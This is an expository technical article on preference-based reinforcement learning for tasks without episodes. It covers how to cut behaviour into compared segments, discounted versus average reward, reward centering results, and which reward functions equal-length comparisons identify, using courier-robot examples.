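# Choosing which stretches of behaviour to compare when a task never ends

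## Comparing behaviour when there are no episodes

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent without specifying its goal in advance. A person, or a model used in place of one, compares two samples of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm then searches for a reward function that fits these choices by assigning a number to each step of behaviour, and the agent trains to collect as much reward as it can. The method suits goals that people can recognise but can't demonstrate or define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

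In their set-up, the agent acts and its behaviour is recorded. Software cuts pairs of clips from the record, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to the labeller, the person or model that chooses between them. A learning program refits the reward function to all the answers so far, the agent trains on the new version, and the cycle repeats. The core of this method is still in use. *UBP2* (2026), a method for making good use of a limited number of comparisons, samples clips of one fixed length uniformly from the recorded behaviour, adds up the learned reward inside each and turns the two totals into a probability.

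When a task divides naturally into episodes, such as games or trips through a maze, choosing where to cut behaviour into samples is a minor concern. Many tasks have no such divisions, so the designer has to decide where each sample begins and ends and what the agent should pursue in the long run. These decisions affect which reward functions the designer can distinguish using the labeller's answers.

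### Tasks that go on

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. A transition is one step, consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and the reward function r assigns a number r(s, a, s′) to each transition. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. In preference learning, the agent can try out transitions but can't observe r, so comparisons are used to recover it.

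An episodic task has a terminal state, after which the environment returns to a starting position. A continuing task has no terminal state and no resets. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as examples where the environment cannot be reset. The paper also uses the term for some tasks with resets, such as that of a cleaning robot that gets trapped by cables and requests a return to its charging dock, provided that the rewards after its return still count. The return can be treated as one more transition.

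Suppose a courier robot is at a dock. It can wait there and receive a reward of 1, or it can set out on a five-step round through four other places and back. Once it leaves, it has no decisions to make until it returns. The first four steps give no reward, and the fifth, which brings it back to the dock, gives a reward of 10.

- Waiting: dock → dock, reward 1.
- The round: dock → place 1 → place 2 → place 3 → place 4 → dock, rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 10.

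Waiting therefore earns 1 per step and the round earns 2 per step. There are five states and only one real decision, which the robot faces every time it is at the dock, for ever.

### From a comparison to a reward function

A segment is a finite run of consecutive transitions from the stream of behaviour. A segment of length n contains n transitions and n + 1 states, because it includes the state that the last transition leads to. The labeller sees states and actions but no rewards.

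Given a candidate reward function, the partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards inside it. If the designer thinks that the labeller gives less weight to later steps, the sum becomes

r₀ + d r₁ + d² r₂ + … + dⁿ⁻¹ rₙ₋₁

where d, the within-segment discount, lies between 0 and 1. Setting d = 1 gives back the plain sum. Christiano and colleagues used the plain sum, which amounts to assuming that the labeller does not care when in the clip things happen, and remarked that an explicit or an inferred discount would also have been reasonable.

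Labellers are not perfectly consistent, so the next ingredient is a probability. The logistic choice model, also called the Bradley–Terry model, gives each segment a score f (in the standard version, its partial return) and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp f(A) / [exp f(A) + exp f(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(f(B) − f(A))].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp f(A) gives the second form, which shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A equal f(A) − f(B). Scores of 3 and 1 give A a probability of about 0.88, and so do scores of 103 and 101. The size of the difference matters as well as its sign. Doubling all the rewards raises the difference from 2 to 4 and the probability to about 0.98. If a labeller follows the model, how often they prefer one segment to another therefore indicates how much better it is, provided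 there are enough answers to estimate the probabilities.

The algorithm fits the reward function r by minimising a cross-entropy loss. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's answer. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the loss is about 0.13 if the labeller picked A and 2.13 if the labeller picked B. The algorithm adjusts r to reduce the sum of these losses over all the pairs, which is equivalent to making the observed answers as probable as possible. A verdict of "equally good" counts as half an answer each way. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that the labeller could not compare, and assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

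In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe this standard model and dispute part of it. They keep the logistic form and the convention of pairing segments of equal length, but they doubt that partial return is the right score. Much of their argument depends on where a segment starts and ends, and both vary a great deal in a task without episodes.

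### Totals for a stream that never stops

A labeller judges a few steps, but the agent has to choose a policy for all future steps. It can't compare policies by adding up future rewards, because the total is infinite both for a courier that always waits and for one that always makes the round.

Discounting is the common way to keep the return finite when a task never ends. The discounted return from the current step is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where the planning discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A steady reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The planning discount determines how an agent weighs its future when it picks a policy, and it need not equal d, which describes how a labeller weighs the steps of a clip.

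The alternative is the average reward g, which is the limit of the total reward over the first T steps divided by T as T grows. For some policies and environments this limit does not exist, or depends on where the agent started. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) rules out these cases with a standard condition called unichain. It requires that under any fixed deterministic policy the agent ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. The agent then spends a definite long-run fraction of its time on each state and action, regardless of its starting point. The courier's world meets the condition because every path leads back to the dock.

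Since g is one number for a whole policy, it cannot show that some states are better to be in than others. The differential value h does this by adding up how far each reward from a given state onward exceeds g. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, A to B to C and back to A, in which the step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the others give 0. Here g = 1. Starting from A, the running total of the excess goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and never settles, but its long-run average is 1, so h(A) = 1. Similarly, h(B) = −1 and h(C) = 0. Being at A rather than B is therefore worth a one-time gain of 2 units of reward.

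The discounted value of a state and its differential value are closely related. As Naik and colleagues set out, following a result from 1962,

discounted value of s = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

In the loop with γ = 0.99, the discounted values of A, B and C are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the 100 they share leaves very nearly 1, −1 and 0. At lower values of γ, the best policy under the discounted criterion can differ from the best under the average criterion. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) rejects discounting as an objective for continuing tasks in which the agent has to generalise across states.

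### Rewards that amount to the same thing

Different reward functions can call for the same behaviour. The best-known example is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition from s to s′. Along an endless path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the additions to the discounted return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

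Each positive term cancels against the negative term in the next bracket, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses equally and the best ones stay the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves this and a converse, that apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the best policies unless one knows more about the environment. In a finite segment, a term for the last state also remains.

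Reward learning therefore needs a way to state how much the data determine about the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which reward functions would still fit an unlimited supply of data. The data identify the reward up to a set of transformations if two reward functions fit equally well exactly when one of those transformations turns the first into the second. For instance, someone who knows only which policies are optimal cannot tell r from 2r, or from r with shaping added. This ambiguity is harmful when the reward functions that fit lead to different decisions, and harmless otherwise. When the data are comparisons of segments, the ambiguity depends on how the designer divided the behaviour into segments.

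### What an episode supplies

A reset starts every episode in the same state, or at least in a state drawn from the same distribution. A labeller who compares whole episodes is therefore judging how the agent handled much the same situation. Christiano and colleagues could not put the agent into a state of their choosing, so their segments generally began in different states, and they acknowledged that this complicates interpreting the answers. In the courier example, a clip that starts at place 4 shows a payment of 10 on its first step, although the robot made its only decision, to set out, before the clip began.

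The end of an episode matters for a similar reason. No reward, positive or negative, follows a terminal state, but in a continuing task more reward can always follow the end of a segment. For example, a courier clip that ends on arrival at place 4 misses the payment, which comes one step later. Knox and colleagues identify a special case in which partial return and their own score, which takes the start and end states into account, give identical preference probabilities. Transitions must be deterministic, and both segments must start in the same state and end in terminal states. This case never arises in a continuing task, which has no terminal states.

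Episodes also settle how long the compared stretches should be. The designer can show each episode whole, and if all episodes run for the same number of steps, both sides of a comparison are the same length. A continuing task has a trajectory that never ends, so it cannot be shown whole. Even long finite trajectories are a burden to evaluate. Assmus (2026) points out in *SP3O* that feedback on entire trajectories can demand significant effort from a human evaluator, and proposes a method that works from segments.

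Resets also keep the agent in familiar states. Wan and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms on simulated robots, both without resets and with a small chance of a random reset at every step. Performance was generally significantly better with resets. In one run without them, the angle at the front tip of a swimming robot drifted from 0 to about −50 radians over the first million steps, so the learner kept encountering new states. Two clips taken far apart in such a run may share no states.

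If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn from the ending that falling matters, whatever the labeller thinks. Christiano and colleagues wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance, so they replaced the early endings in the robot tasks with a penalty. In the Atari games, they still reset the environment but hid the ends of games from the agent, which effectively turned play into one continuous episode.

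### The order of the choices

A designer who faces an unbroken stream meets the choices in roughly this order.

1. What should the agent maximise in the long run: discounted return, and with which γ, or average reward?
2. Must the two segments in a pair have equal length?
3. How many steps should a segment run?
4. Should the cuts fall at regular intervals, or at events such as the courier's return to the dock?
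5. Should a segment's score make allowance for the state it starts in and the state it leaves the agent in?
6. Which segments from the stream should go together in a pair?
7. What within-segment discount d should the model attribute to the labeller, and what follows if it differs from γ?
8. Is a reward function necessary at all? Assmus goes from segment preferences straight to an estimate of how much better one policy is than another. Colaço Carr and colleagues compare single pairs of state and action, weighted by how often each policy produces them in the long run.

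## Choosing between discounted and average reward

Discounted and average reward both turn an endless sequence of rewards into one number, but they weight the steps differently. In a discounted return, a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight and the first 500 more than 99%. In an average over an endless sequence, any finite number of steps has zero weight, so a courier robot that idled for a year before starting its rounds would have the same average reward as one that started at once.

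In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) call average reward the natural objective for many continuing tasks, because an agent that discounts future reward can give up long-term benefits for short-term gains, as in the courier example.

### The courier's decision

Waiting at the dock has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ). The round pays 10 on its fifth step, which has weight γ⁴, and again every five steps after that:

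10γ⁴ + 10γ⁹ + 10γ¹⁴ + … = 10γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵).

The round is worth more when 10γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵) > 1/(1 − γ), which simplifies to

10γ⁴ > 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴.

The left side is the payment for one round and the right side is five steps of waiting, both valued from the dock. They are equal at γ ≈ 0.739.

| | Waiting | The round |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted return, γ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.65 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.7 | 3.33 | 2.89 |
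| Discounted return, γ = 0.8 | 5.00 | 6.09 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 10.00 | 16.02 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | 100.00 | 196.00 |
| Average reward | 1 | 2 |

The round has the higher average reward whatever the delay, but the discounted ranking depends on how long the payment takes. If the round took 50 steps and paid 100 at the end, it would still earn 2 per step, but the γ at which that ranking switches would rise to about 0.975. With 500 steps and a payment of 1,000, it would rise to about 0.9975, and an agent using the common setting of 0.99 would stay at the dock for ever.

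The switching point rises from 0.739 to 0.975 in the same way if the software divides each step into ten shorter ones, even if nothing in the robot's world changes. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, compares this dependence on step length to the difference between annual and monthly interest rates. A discount therefore means little until the designer has fixed how much time a step covers.

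### What each objective requires

Discounting requires choosing a value of γ and, in most practical problems, deciding which starting states count. The second decision is unnecessary if the agent can choose its action separately in every state, because some policy then has the highest discounted value from every state. In large problems, the agent has to use a compact representation, such as a neural network, that cannot express every possible policy, so the best policy it can express may depend on the starting state.

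Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, A and B, and must take the same action in both because its sensors can't distinguish them. Action X gives a reward of 2 in A and 0 in B, while action Y gives 0 in A and 3 in B. With γ = 0.5, always choosing X has a discounted value of 2.67 from A and 1.33 from B, while always choosing Y has a value of 2 from A and 4 from B. X is better starting from A and Y is better starting from B, so the overall ranking depends on how much weight each starting room gets. The usual solution is to weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) points out that the discounted objective depends on this starting distribution and the average objective does not. In this example, the average reward per step is 1 for X and 1.5 for Y, whichever room the robot starts in.

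Average reward requires the long-run average to exist. In a finite environment, it always does if the policy depends only on the current state, but it may not if the policy also depends on the time. Suppose the courier alternates between waiting and making rounds, in blocks that are each ten times as long as the last. Its running average then swings between about 1.1 and 1.9 for ever. Jiang and colleagues allow for such cases by using the lower limit of the running average, which is about 1.1 here.

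The average reward must also be the same from every starting state, which the unichain condition guarantees. For example, suppose a robot can travel between two docks, and waiting gives a reward of 1 at the first and 3 at the second. Under the policy "wait wherever you are", the average is 1 or 3 depending on where the robot starts. Each dock is then a separate set of states that the robot never leaves, so the unichain condition fails, and ranking this policy against others again requires weighting the starting states.

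A weaker condition is often enough. An environment is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, ignoring states it eventually stops visiting under every policy. The two-dock environment meets this condition. The robot can always drive to the better dock, so the best achievable average is 3 from either one, even though under some poor policies the average depends on where the robot starts.

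If the road ran only from the better dock to the worse one, a single wrong turn would leave the robot earning 2 less per step forever. Wan and colleagues avoided such traps when they designed robot tasks without resets. They gave a four-legged robot a wider range of leg movement so that it could recover after flipping over, and they note that a simulated one-legged hopper would be unsuitable because it cannot get up after a fall. When traps are possible, no learning algorithm can guarantee a good policy, since the agent may enter one while exploring. Discounted values remain well defined in such a world, but using them does not remove this risk.

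### Blackwell optimality

In the courier's world, every discount above 0.739 gives the same policy as the average. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state for every discount γ from some critical value below 1 up to 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) reviews the theory. Every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell-optimal policy, and the range of discounts from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. The courier has two intervals, one for waiting and one for the round.

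A Blackwell-optimal policy always maximises average reward, because the discounted value of a state is roughly g/(1 − γ) + h, and as γ approaches 1, any difference between policies in the average reward g outweighs any difference in h. But a policy that maximises average reward may not be Blackwell optimal. Suppose the courier robot begins in a garage with two exits to the dock, one of which gives a single bonus of 5. If the robot then makes rounds for ever, its average reward is 2 whichever exit it takes, but only taking the exit with the bonus is Blackwell optimal.

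A series of increasingly strict criteria lies between the two, which Dewanto and Gallagher trace to work from 1969. The least strict compares policies by their average reward, g, alone. The next breaks ties using h, and later ones use further terms of the same expansion until they reach Blackwell optimality. A designer who cares about one-off events, such as damage during start-up, therefore needs a stricter criterion than average reward.

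### The argument over discounting

Critics of discounting rely on the fact that a policy's discounted values always average to g/(1 − γ) when each state is weighted by the fraction of time the policy spends there in the long run. If the agent starts in a state drawn from those long-run frequencies, its state at every later step follows the same frequencies. The expected reward is then g on every step, so the discounted sum is g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ).

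The courier's round confirms this. With γ = 0.5, the values at the dock and the four places are 0.65, 1.29, 2.58, 5.16 and 10.32. Their mean is 4, which equals 2/(1 − 0.5). A robot that always waits stays at the dock, where its value is 2. The round therefore has the higher mean value (4 against 2), although waiting has the higher value at the dock (2 against 0.65).

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* uses the identity to argue that discounting does not belong in the objective of a continuing task. Ranking all policies requires combining each policy's state values into a single number. If states are weighted by their long-run frequency, γ does not affect the ranking, because 1/(1 − γ) multiplies every policy's g equally. Weighting them by where the agent starts gives too much importance to early steps and to states that may never recur. Any other fixed weighting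 requires extra information from the designer and effectively defines a different problem.

Common algorithms do not maximise the long-run weighted value. Q-learning, for example, estimates the discounted value of each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With γ = 0.5, it would keep the courier at the dock. Changing γ therefore changes the problem the algorithm solves.

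Raising γ above the critical value would fix this, but that value depends on the dynamics of the environment, which the agent doesn't know. Learning also tends to become less stable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats these objections and adds that methods using function approximation may fail when the gap in value between actions collapses, as it can over long horizons. For the courier, waiting one extra step before starting its rounds lowers the value from 196.00 to 195.04 at γ = 0.99, and from about 1,996 to about 1,995 at γ = 0.999. The gap stays near 1 while the values grow tenfold, so a neural network must estimate them with a smaller relative error to choose correctly.

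One defence of discounting is that some environments include a real discount. Dewanto and Gallagher give interest, inflation and random termination as examples. If a robot has a probability 1 − γ of breaking down permanently at each step, its chance of still running after t steps is γᵗ, and its expected total reward before the breakdown equals the discounted return. A courier with a 30% risk of breakdown per step is right to wait at the dock. However, this defence requires the risk to be the same in every state and for every action, and a robot that will eventually break down is not strictly in a continuing task.

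Another defence of discounting is that it makes the computation easier. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) describes how to find average-optimal policies by solving discounted problems. The standard update for discounted values is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor. The corresponding update for average reward is not a contraction and may have several solutions. This defence keeps average reward as the goal and uses γ only to reach it, which the critics do not rule out, so the two sides are much closer than their papers' titles suggest. The remaining question is whether a discounted algorithm can run with γ high enough to find the policy with the best average.

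### Experiments with reward centering

Naik and colleagues tested reward centering, a way of making high discount factors workable. They measured success by average reward and treated γ as a setting of the algorithm. They wanted to remove the term g/(1 − γ), which adds the same large amount to the value of every state and does not affect which action is better. To do this, the learner keeps an estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward before updating its values.

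The simplest estimate is a running mean of past rewards. This is inaccurate when the agent learns about one policy while following another, because the mean reflects the policy it follows. For such cases, Naik and colleagues adjusted the estimate using the temporal-difference error, the difference between the current value estimate and the one implied by the latest reward and the next state.

One of their tasks was a queue for a set of servers. At each step, a job arrives with one of four priorities, and the agent either accepts it for a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on its priority, or rejects it for no reward. They ran Q-learning 50 times with and without centering and recorded the size of the learned values in the states the agent visited late in training.

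| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without centering | 4.78 | 26.57 | 267.91 | 1,434.47 |
| With centering | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The uncentered values grow almost in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) up to γ = 0.99. At 0.999 the same pattern would give about 2,700, so the learner's estimates were probably still rising towards the correct level when training ended. Its performance also got worse at high discount factors. With centering, the learner matched or outperformed the standard method at every discount factor, and its performance kept improving as γ rose to 1 across a wide range of settings.

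Naik and colleagues then added a constant of −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward. In a continuing task, this doesn't change the ranking of policies, because adding c to each reward raises every policy's average by c and every discounted value by c/(1 − γ). (In an episodic task, it can. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 1 makes every reward zero, so the agent has no incentive to reach the goal quickly.) Standard Q-learning nevertheless behaved very differently depending on the constant, while the centered learner behaved much the same with all of them. This sensitivity matters for preference learning because comparisons of equal-length segments leave such a constant undetermined, and the reward function fitted to them may contain a large one.

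The 2025 study by Wan and colleagues repeated these tests on a larger scale. They used 15 simulated robot tasks, of which five had no resets, five had automatic resets and five let the agent decide when to reset. They ran each of four algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) ten times per task, for 3 million steps per run. They compared final reward rates, measured as the improvement over a policy that acts at random, so a change of −100% means that the agent did no better than random.

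Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the result in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. On a humanoid robot with automatic resets, the four algorithms' results fell by between 42% and 75%. The clearest exception was a swimming robot, where the higher γ increased the improvement of TD3 and SAC roughly eightfold, although no algorithm had swum well in most runs at 0.99. Adding 100 to every reward did more damage, lowering 59 of the 60 results and leaving the agent worse than random in about a dozen cases.

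Centering improved or maintained performance in nearly every case. In runs of 1 million steps, the average gains across the 15 tasks were 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. Most of the SAC average comes from a 2,273% gain on the swimming robot, and the average over the other 14 tasks is about 7%. On six Atari games, a fifth algorithm, DQN, gained 11% on average.

Centering completely removed the harm from the added constant, but it only reduced the harm from a high discount factor. Naik and colleagues had found no loss of long-term performance as γ approached 1, but in these larger tasks there was still a notable loss in many cases. The practical case for centering a learned reward is therefore strong, but the designer still has to tune γ. These results also don't show that discounted algorithms are the best way to achieve a high average reward, because Wan and colleagues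 did not test algorithms built for average reward.

### Which preferences lead to which objective

The designer can also start from preferences and ask which objective they imply. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, do this for preferences over finite histories of behaviour and over lotteries between them, such as a coin toss that decides which of two histories occurs. They begin with four standard axioms from the economic theory of rational choice:

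- Completeness: the designer can rank any two options or call them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

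Together these give every history a numerical utility u, whose expected value ranks the lotteries. The utility may still depend on the whole history in a way that no sum of per-step rewards can match. A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, rules this out. Put the same transition t in front of two histories A and B. The axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

so the extra step scales the strength of the preference by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the usual way of building up a return one reward at a time.

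If γ(t) is the same number below 1 for every transition, the objective is discounted reward. If it is 1 for every transition, the objective is total reward, which leads to average reward in an endless stream. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected total reward over the first n steps is at least as large for every n beyond some point. By this definition, a policy with a higher average reward is always better. If two policies have the same average, the one whose total stays ahead is better, so the courier would leave the garage by the exit with the bonus.

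A designer can test for γ = 1 with a coin toss between a delivery that earns reward immediately and a stretch in which nothing happens. Before the toss, the designer chooses which outcome to delay by one idle step. With γ = 1 the choice doesn't matter, because the idle step is equally likely to occur either way. A designer who would rather delay the empty stretch is discounting.

Pitis reaches a different result from seven axioms about pairs consisting of a state and the policy the agent follows from there. Four resemble the standard axioms above. The fifth treats policies as equally good if they produce identical behaviour, and the sixth requires that the plan an agent prefers before an action is still the one it prefers immediately afterwards. The last, horizon continuity, concerns an agent that follows one policy for n steps and then switches permanently to another. As n grows, the value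 of doing this must approach the value of always following the first policy.

Discounted reward satisfies horizon continuity because the discounted total of all rewards after step n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Average reward violates it. If the courier makes rounds for n steps and then waits for ever, its average is 1 however large n is, but if it makes rounds for ever, its average is 2. Choosing average reward means accepting that a million good rounds count for nothing if the robot stops afterwards. With discounted reward, a good future matters less simply because another step comes before it. Neither choice is obviously irrational, and either can be a reasonable approximation for a machine that will run for a long but finite time.

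Pitis's axioms do not lead to a single fixed γ either. They allow the discount to vary with the state and action, and even to exceed 1 in places, as long as there is discounting in the long run. In one example, an agent walks for ever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down but not climb up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns values to various ways of jumping down, and no reward function on these three states with a fixed γ reproduces all the values. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best behaviour put the middle path above the high one.

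Pitis also proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the best policy its correct value in every state. The errors are in the values of suboptimal policies, so this result is of limited help in preference learning, where labellers mostly compare imperfect behaviour. Further complications arise if the labeller judges clips by one objective while the agent plans by the other, or if the labeller's preferences violate the axioms so badly that no reward function fits them.

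## What equal-length comparisons reveal about the reward

Preference-learning systems usually compare segments of one fixed length. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind do not fully determine the reward function. In a task that never ends, the undetermined part does not affect which policy is best, as long as the labeller's choices follow the logistic model. If the labeller instead always picks the higher-scoring segment, two reward functions under which opposite behaviour is best can both fit all the answers.

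### Assumptions

The calculation below assumes that:

- the labeller scores a segment by its partial return, with a within-segment discount d that the designer knows;
- choices follow the logistic model with a known scale, so that one unit of reward always changes the log-odds by the same known amount;
- the labeller compares all pairs of n-step segments that can occur, without limit;
- every step has a successor.

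With unlimited answers, the designer knows the exact probability of each choice. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which deals with labellers of unequal reliability, proves that each probability determines the difference between the two returns when the scale is fixed. If the scale is unknown, the labels determine returns only up to a shift and a change of scale, because doubling every reward and halving the labeller's sensitivity leaves all the probabilities the same. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best, so knowing it is mainly a convenience.

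The labeller also does not need to compare every pair. The proof in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* relies on a chain of comparisons that links every trajectory to every other, and the same reasoning works for segments. If the segments fell into two groups with no comparisons linking them, the designer would know the differences within each group but not how the groups compare.

### Sliding the window by one step

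Skalse and colleagues prove several theorems about comparisons but leave open what happens when segments have a minimum and a maximum length. For a single fixed length, we can work out the answer with a little algebra.

Let r and r′ be two reward functions that fit all the answers equally well, and let D = r′ − r. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so replacing r with r′ must change every segment's score by the same amount, k. For any n consecutive transitions x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, this means that

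D(x₀) + d D(x₁) + … + dⁿ⁻¹ D(xₙ₋₁) = k.

Every step has a successor, so the path continues with another transition, xₙ. The window that starts one step later must also sum to k:

D(x₁) + d D(x₂) + … + dⁿ⁻¹ D(xₙ) = k.

Multiply the second equation by d and subtract it from the first. All the terms that the two windows share cancel, leaving

D(x₀) = k(1 − d) + dⁿ D(xₙ).

Suppose first that d is below 1. The constant c = k(1 − d)/(1 − dⁿ) satisfies this equation, and subtracting c from both sides gives

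D(x₀) − c = dⁿ [D(xₙ) − c].

So the deviation from c at any transition is a fixed fraction of the deviation n steps later. With d = 0.9 and n = 5, the fraction is 0.59. A finite task has some transition where the deviation is largest. If that deviation were not zero, the deviation n steps later would be even larger, which is impossible. D therefore equals c everywhere, and the comparisons identify the reward up to an added constant.

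When d = 1, the equation becomes D(x₀) = D(xₙ), so D repeats every n steps along every path. This usually forces D to be constant as well. For example, suppose n = 5 and the courier robot can wait at its dock or make a five-step round. Let w be the value of D on a waiting step, and let D₁ to D₅ be its values on the steps of the round.

- Five waits: 5w = k.
- A complete round: D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ = k.
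- One wait and the first four steps of the round: w + D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ = k.
- Two waits and the first three steps: 2w + D₁ + D₂ + D₃ = k.

Subtracting the third line from the second gives D₅ = w, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives D₄ = w. Continuing in this way shows that all six values equal k/5.

The argument works because waiting shifts the rounds by one step relative to the window. In some tasks, the agent can't shift them this way. The period of a task is the largest number that divides the length of every loop in it. The courier's task has loops of one step and five steps, so its period is 1. If the agent can get from any transition to any other in a task with period p, it can do so in any sufficiently large number of steps that leaves the right remainder for those two transitions when divided by p. If n and p have no common factor greater than 1, some large multiple of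 n leaves that remainder, so D must have the same value at both transitions. If their greatest common factor is q, D can take q different values in rotation.

### When the segment length matches the rhythm of the task

The robot that alternates between rooms A and B has a period of 2. Suppose that it can now choose its action separately in each room. These two reward functions fit every comparison of two-step segments equally well when d = 1:

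| | X in A | Y in A | X in B | Y in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| r′ | 7 | 5 | −5 | −2 |

The second reward function adds 5 to every reward in A and subtracts 5 from every reward in B. A two-step segment always contains one step in each room, so the changes cancel. For example, choosing X in A and Y in B totals 5 under both functions. A three-step segment contains two steps in the room where it starts, so its total rises by 5 if it starts in A and falls by 5 if it starts in B. Comparing three-step segments that start in different rooms therefore shows which function is right.

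Longer periods arise in any task with a clock in its state. Consider a heating controller that acts once an hour and knows the time of day. Its period is 24, because it can return to the same state only at the same hour. Every 24-hour segment contains each hour exactly once, whenever it starts. If the designer compares only these segments, the labeller's answers show which action is better at each hour, but not how the reward for being at 3 a.m. differs from the reward for being at 3 p.m. Comparing 25-hour segments would determine the reward except for a constant.

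Discounting inside the segment also removes the pattern, at least in theory. With d = 0.9, changing r to r′ adds 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 to a two-step segment that starts in A and −0.5 to one that starts in B. This shifts the log-odds between them by 1, which is easy to detect. With d = 0.99, the shift is only 0.1. If the two segments were otherwise equal, the probability of preferring the one that starts in A would rise from 0.5 to about 0.525, and the designer would need about 1,600 labels of that pair for the shift to reach two standard errors.

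The nearest published results concern demonstrations. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) ask what an observer can infer from an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps and usually, but not always, chooses well. If transitions are deterministic and the agent always begins in the same state, the observer can infer the total reward of each path up to a constant. The observer must then work back from path totals to single steps, as in the window calculation. Kim and colleagues prove that, when every step is reachable from every other, sufficiently long paths determine the single-step rewards up to a constant if the period is 1, and that no length is enough otherwise. One step that leads back to itself guarantees a period of 1, so they advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay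 still.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) extends this work to random transitions. Its proof shows the leftover pattern explicitly, in that adding c to the rewards in one phase of a periodic task and subtracting c/γ in the next does not change behaviour. Unlike the pattern in the window calculation, this one remains under discounting, because all the paths begin in the same state and so the same phase. Segments cut from a continuing stream can begin in any phase. They can also be much shorter. A path from a single start has to be long enough to reach every part of the task, but even one-step segments cover every transition if the designer can cut them anywhere.

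In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) describe an added constant as the only ambiguity in ordinary preference-based learning, though the two-room robot is an exception. They study a labeller with several goals, such as speed and safety, who may call two trajectories incomparable because each is better on a different goal. In their model, the labeller's answers depend only on the sum of the differences across goals and the spread of those differences. With three or more goals, many sets of reward functions share the same sums and spreads, so the ambiguity goes well beyond a constant. The assumption that a labeller has a single score for each segment is therefore important.

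### Why the leftovers are harmless

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in a continuing task, and is a case of potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues note that giving every state the same potential Φ adds (γ − 1)Φ to every reward, so when γ is below 1 the designer can produce any constant by choosing Φ.

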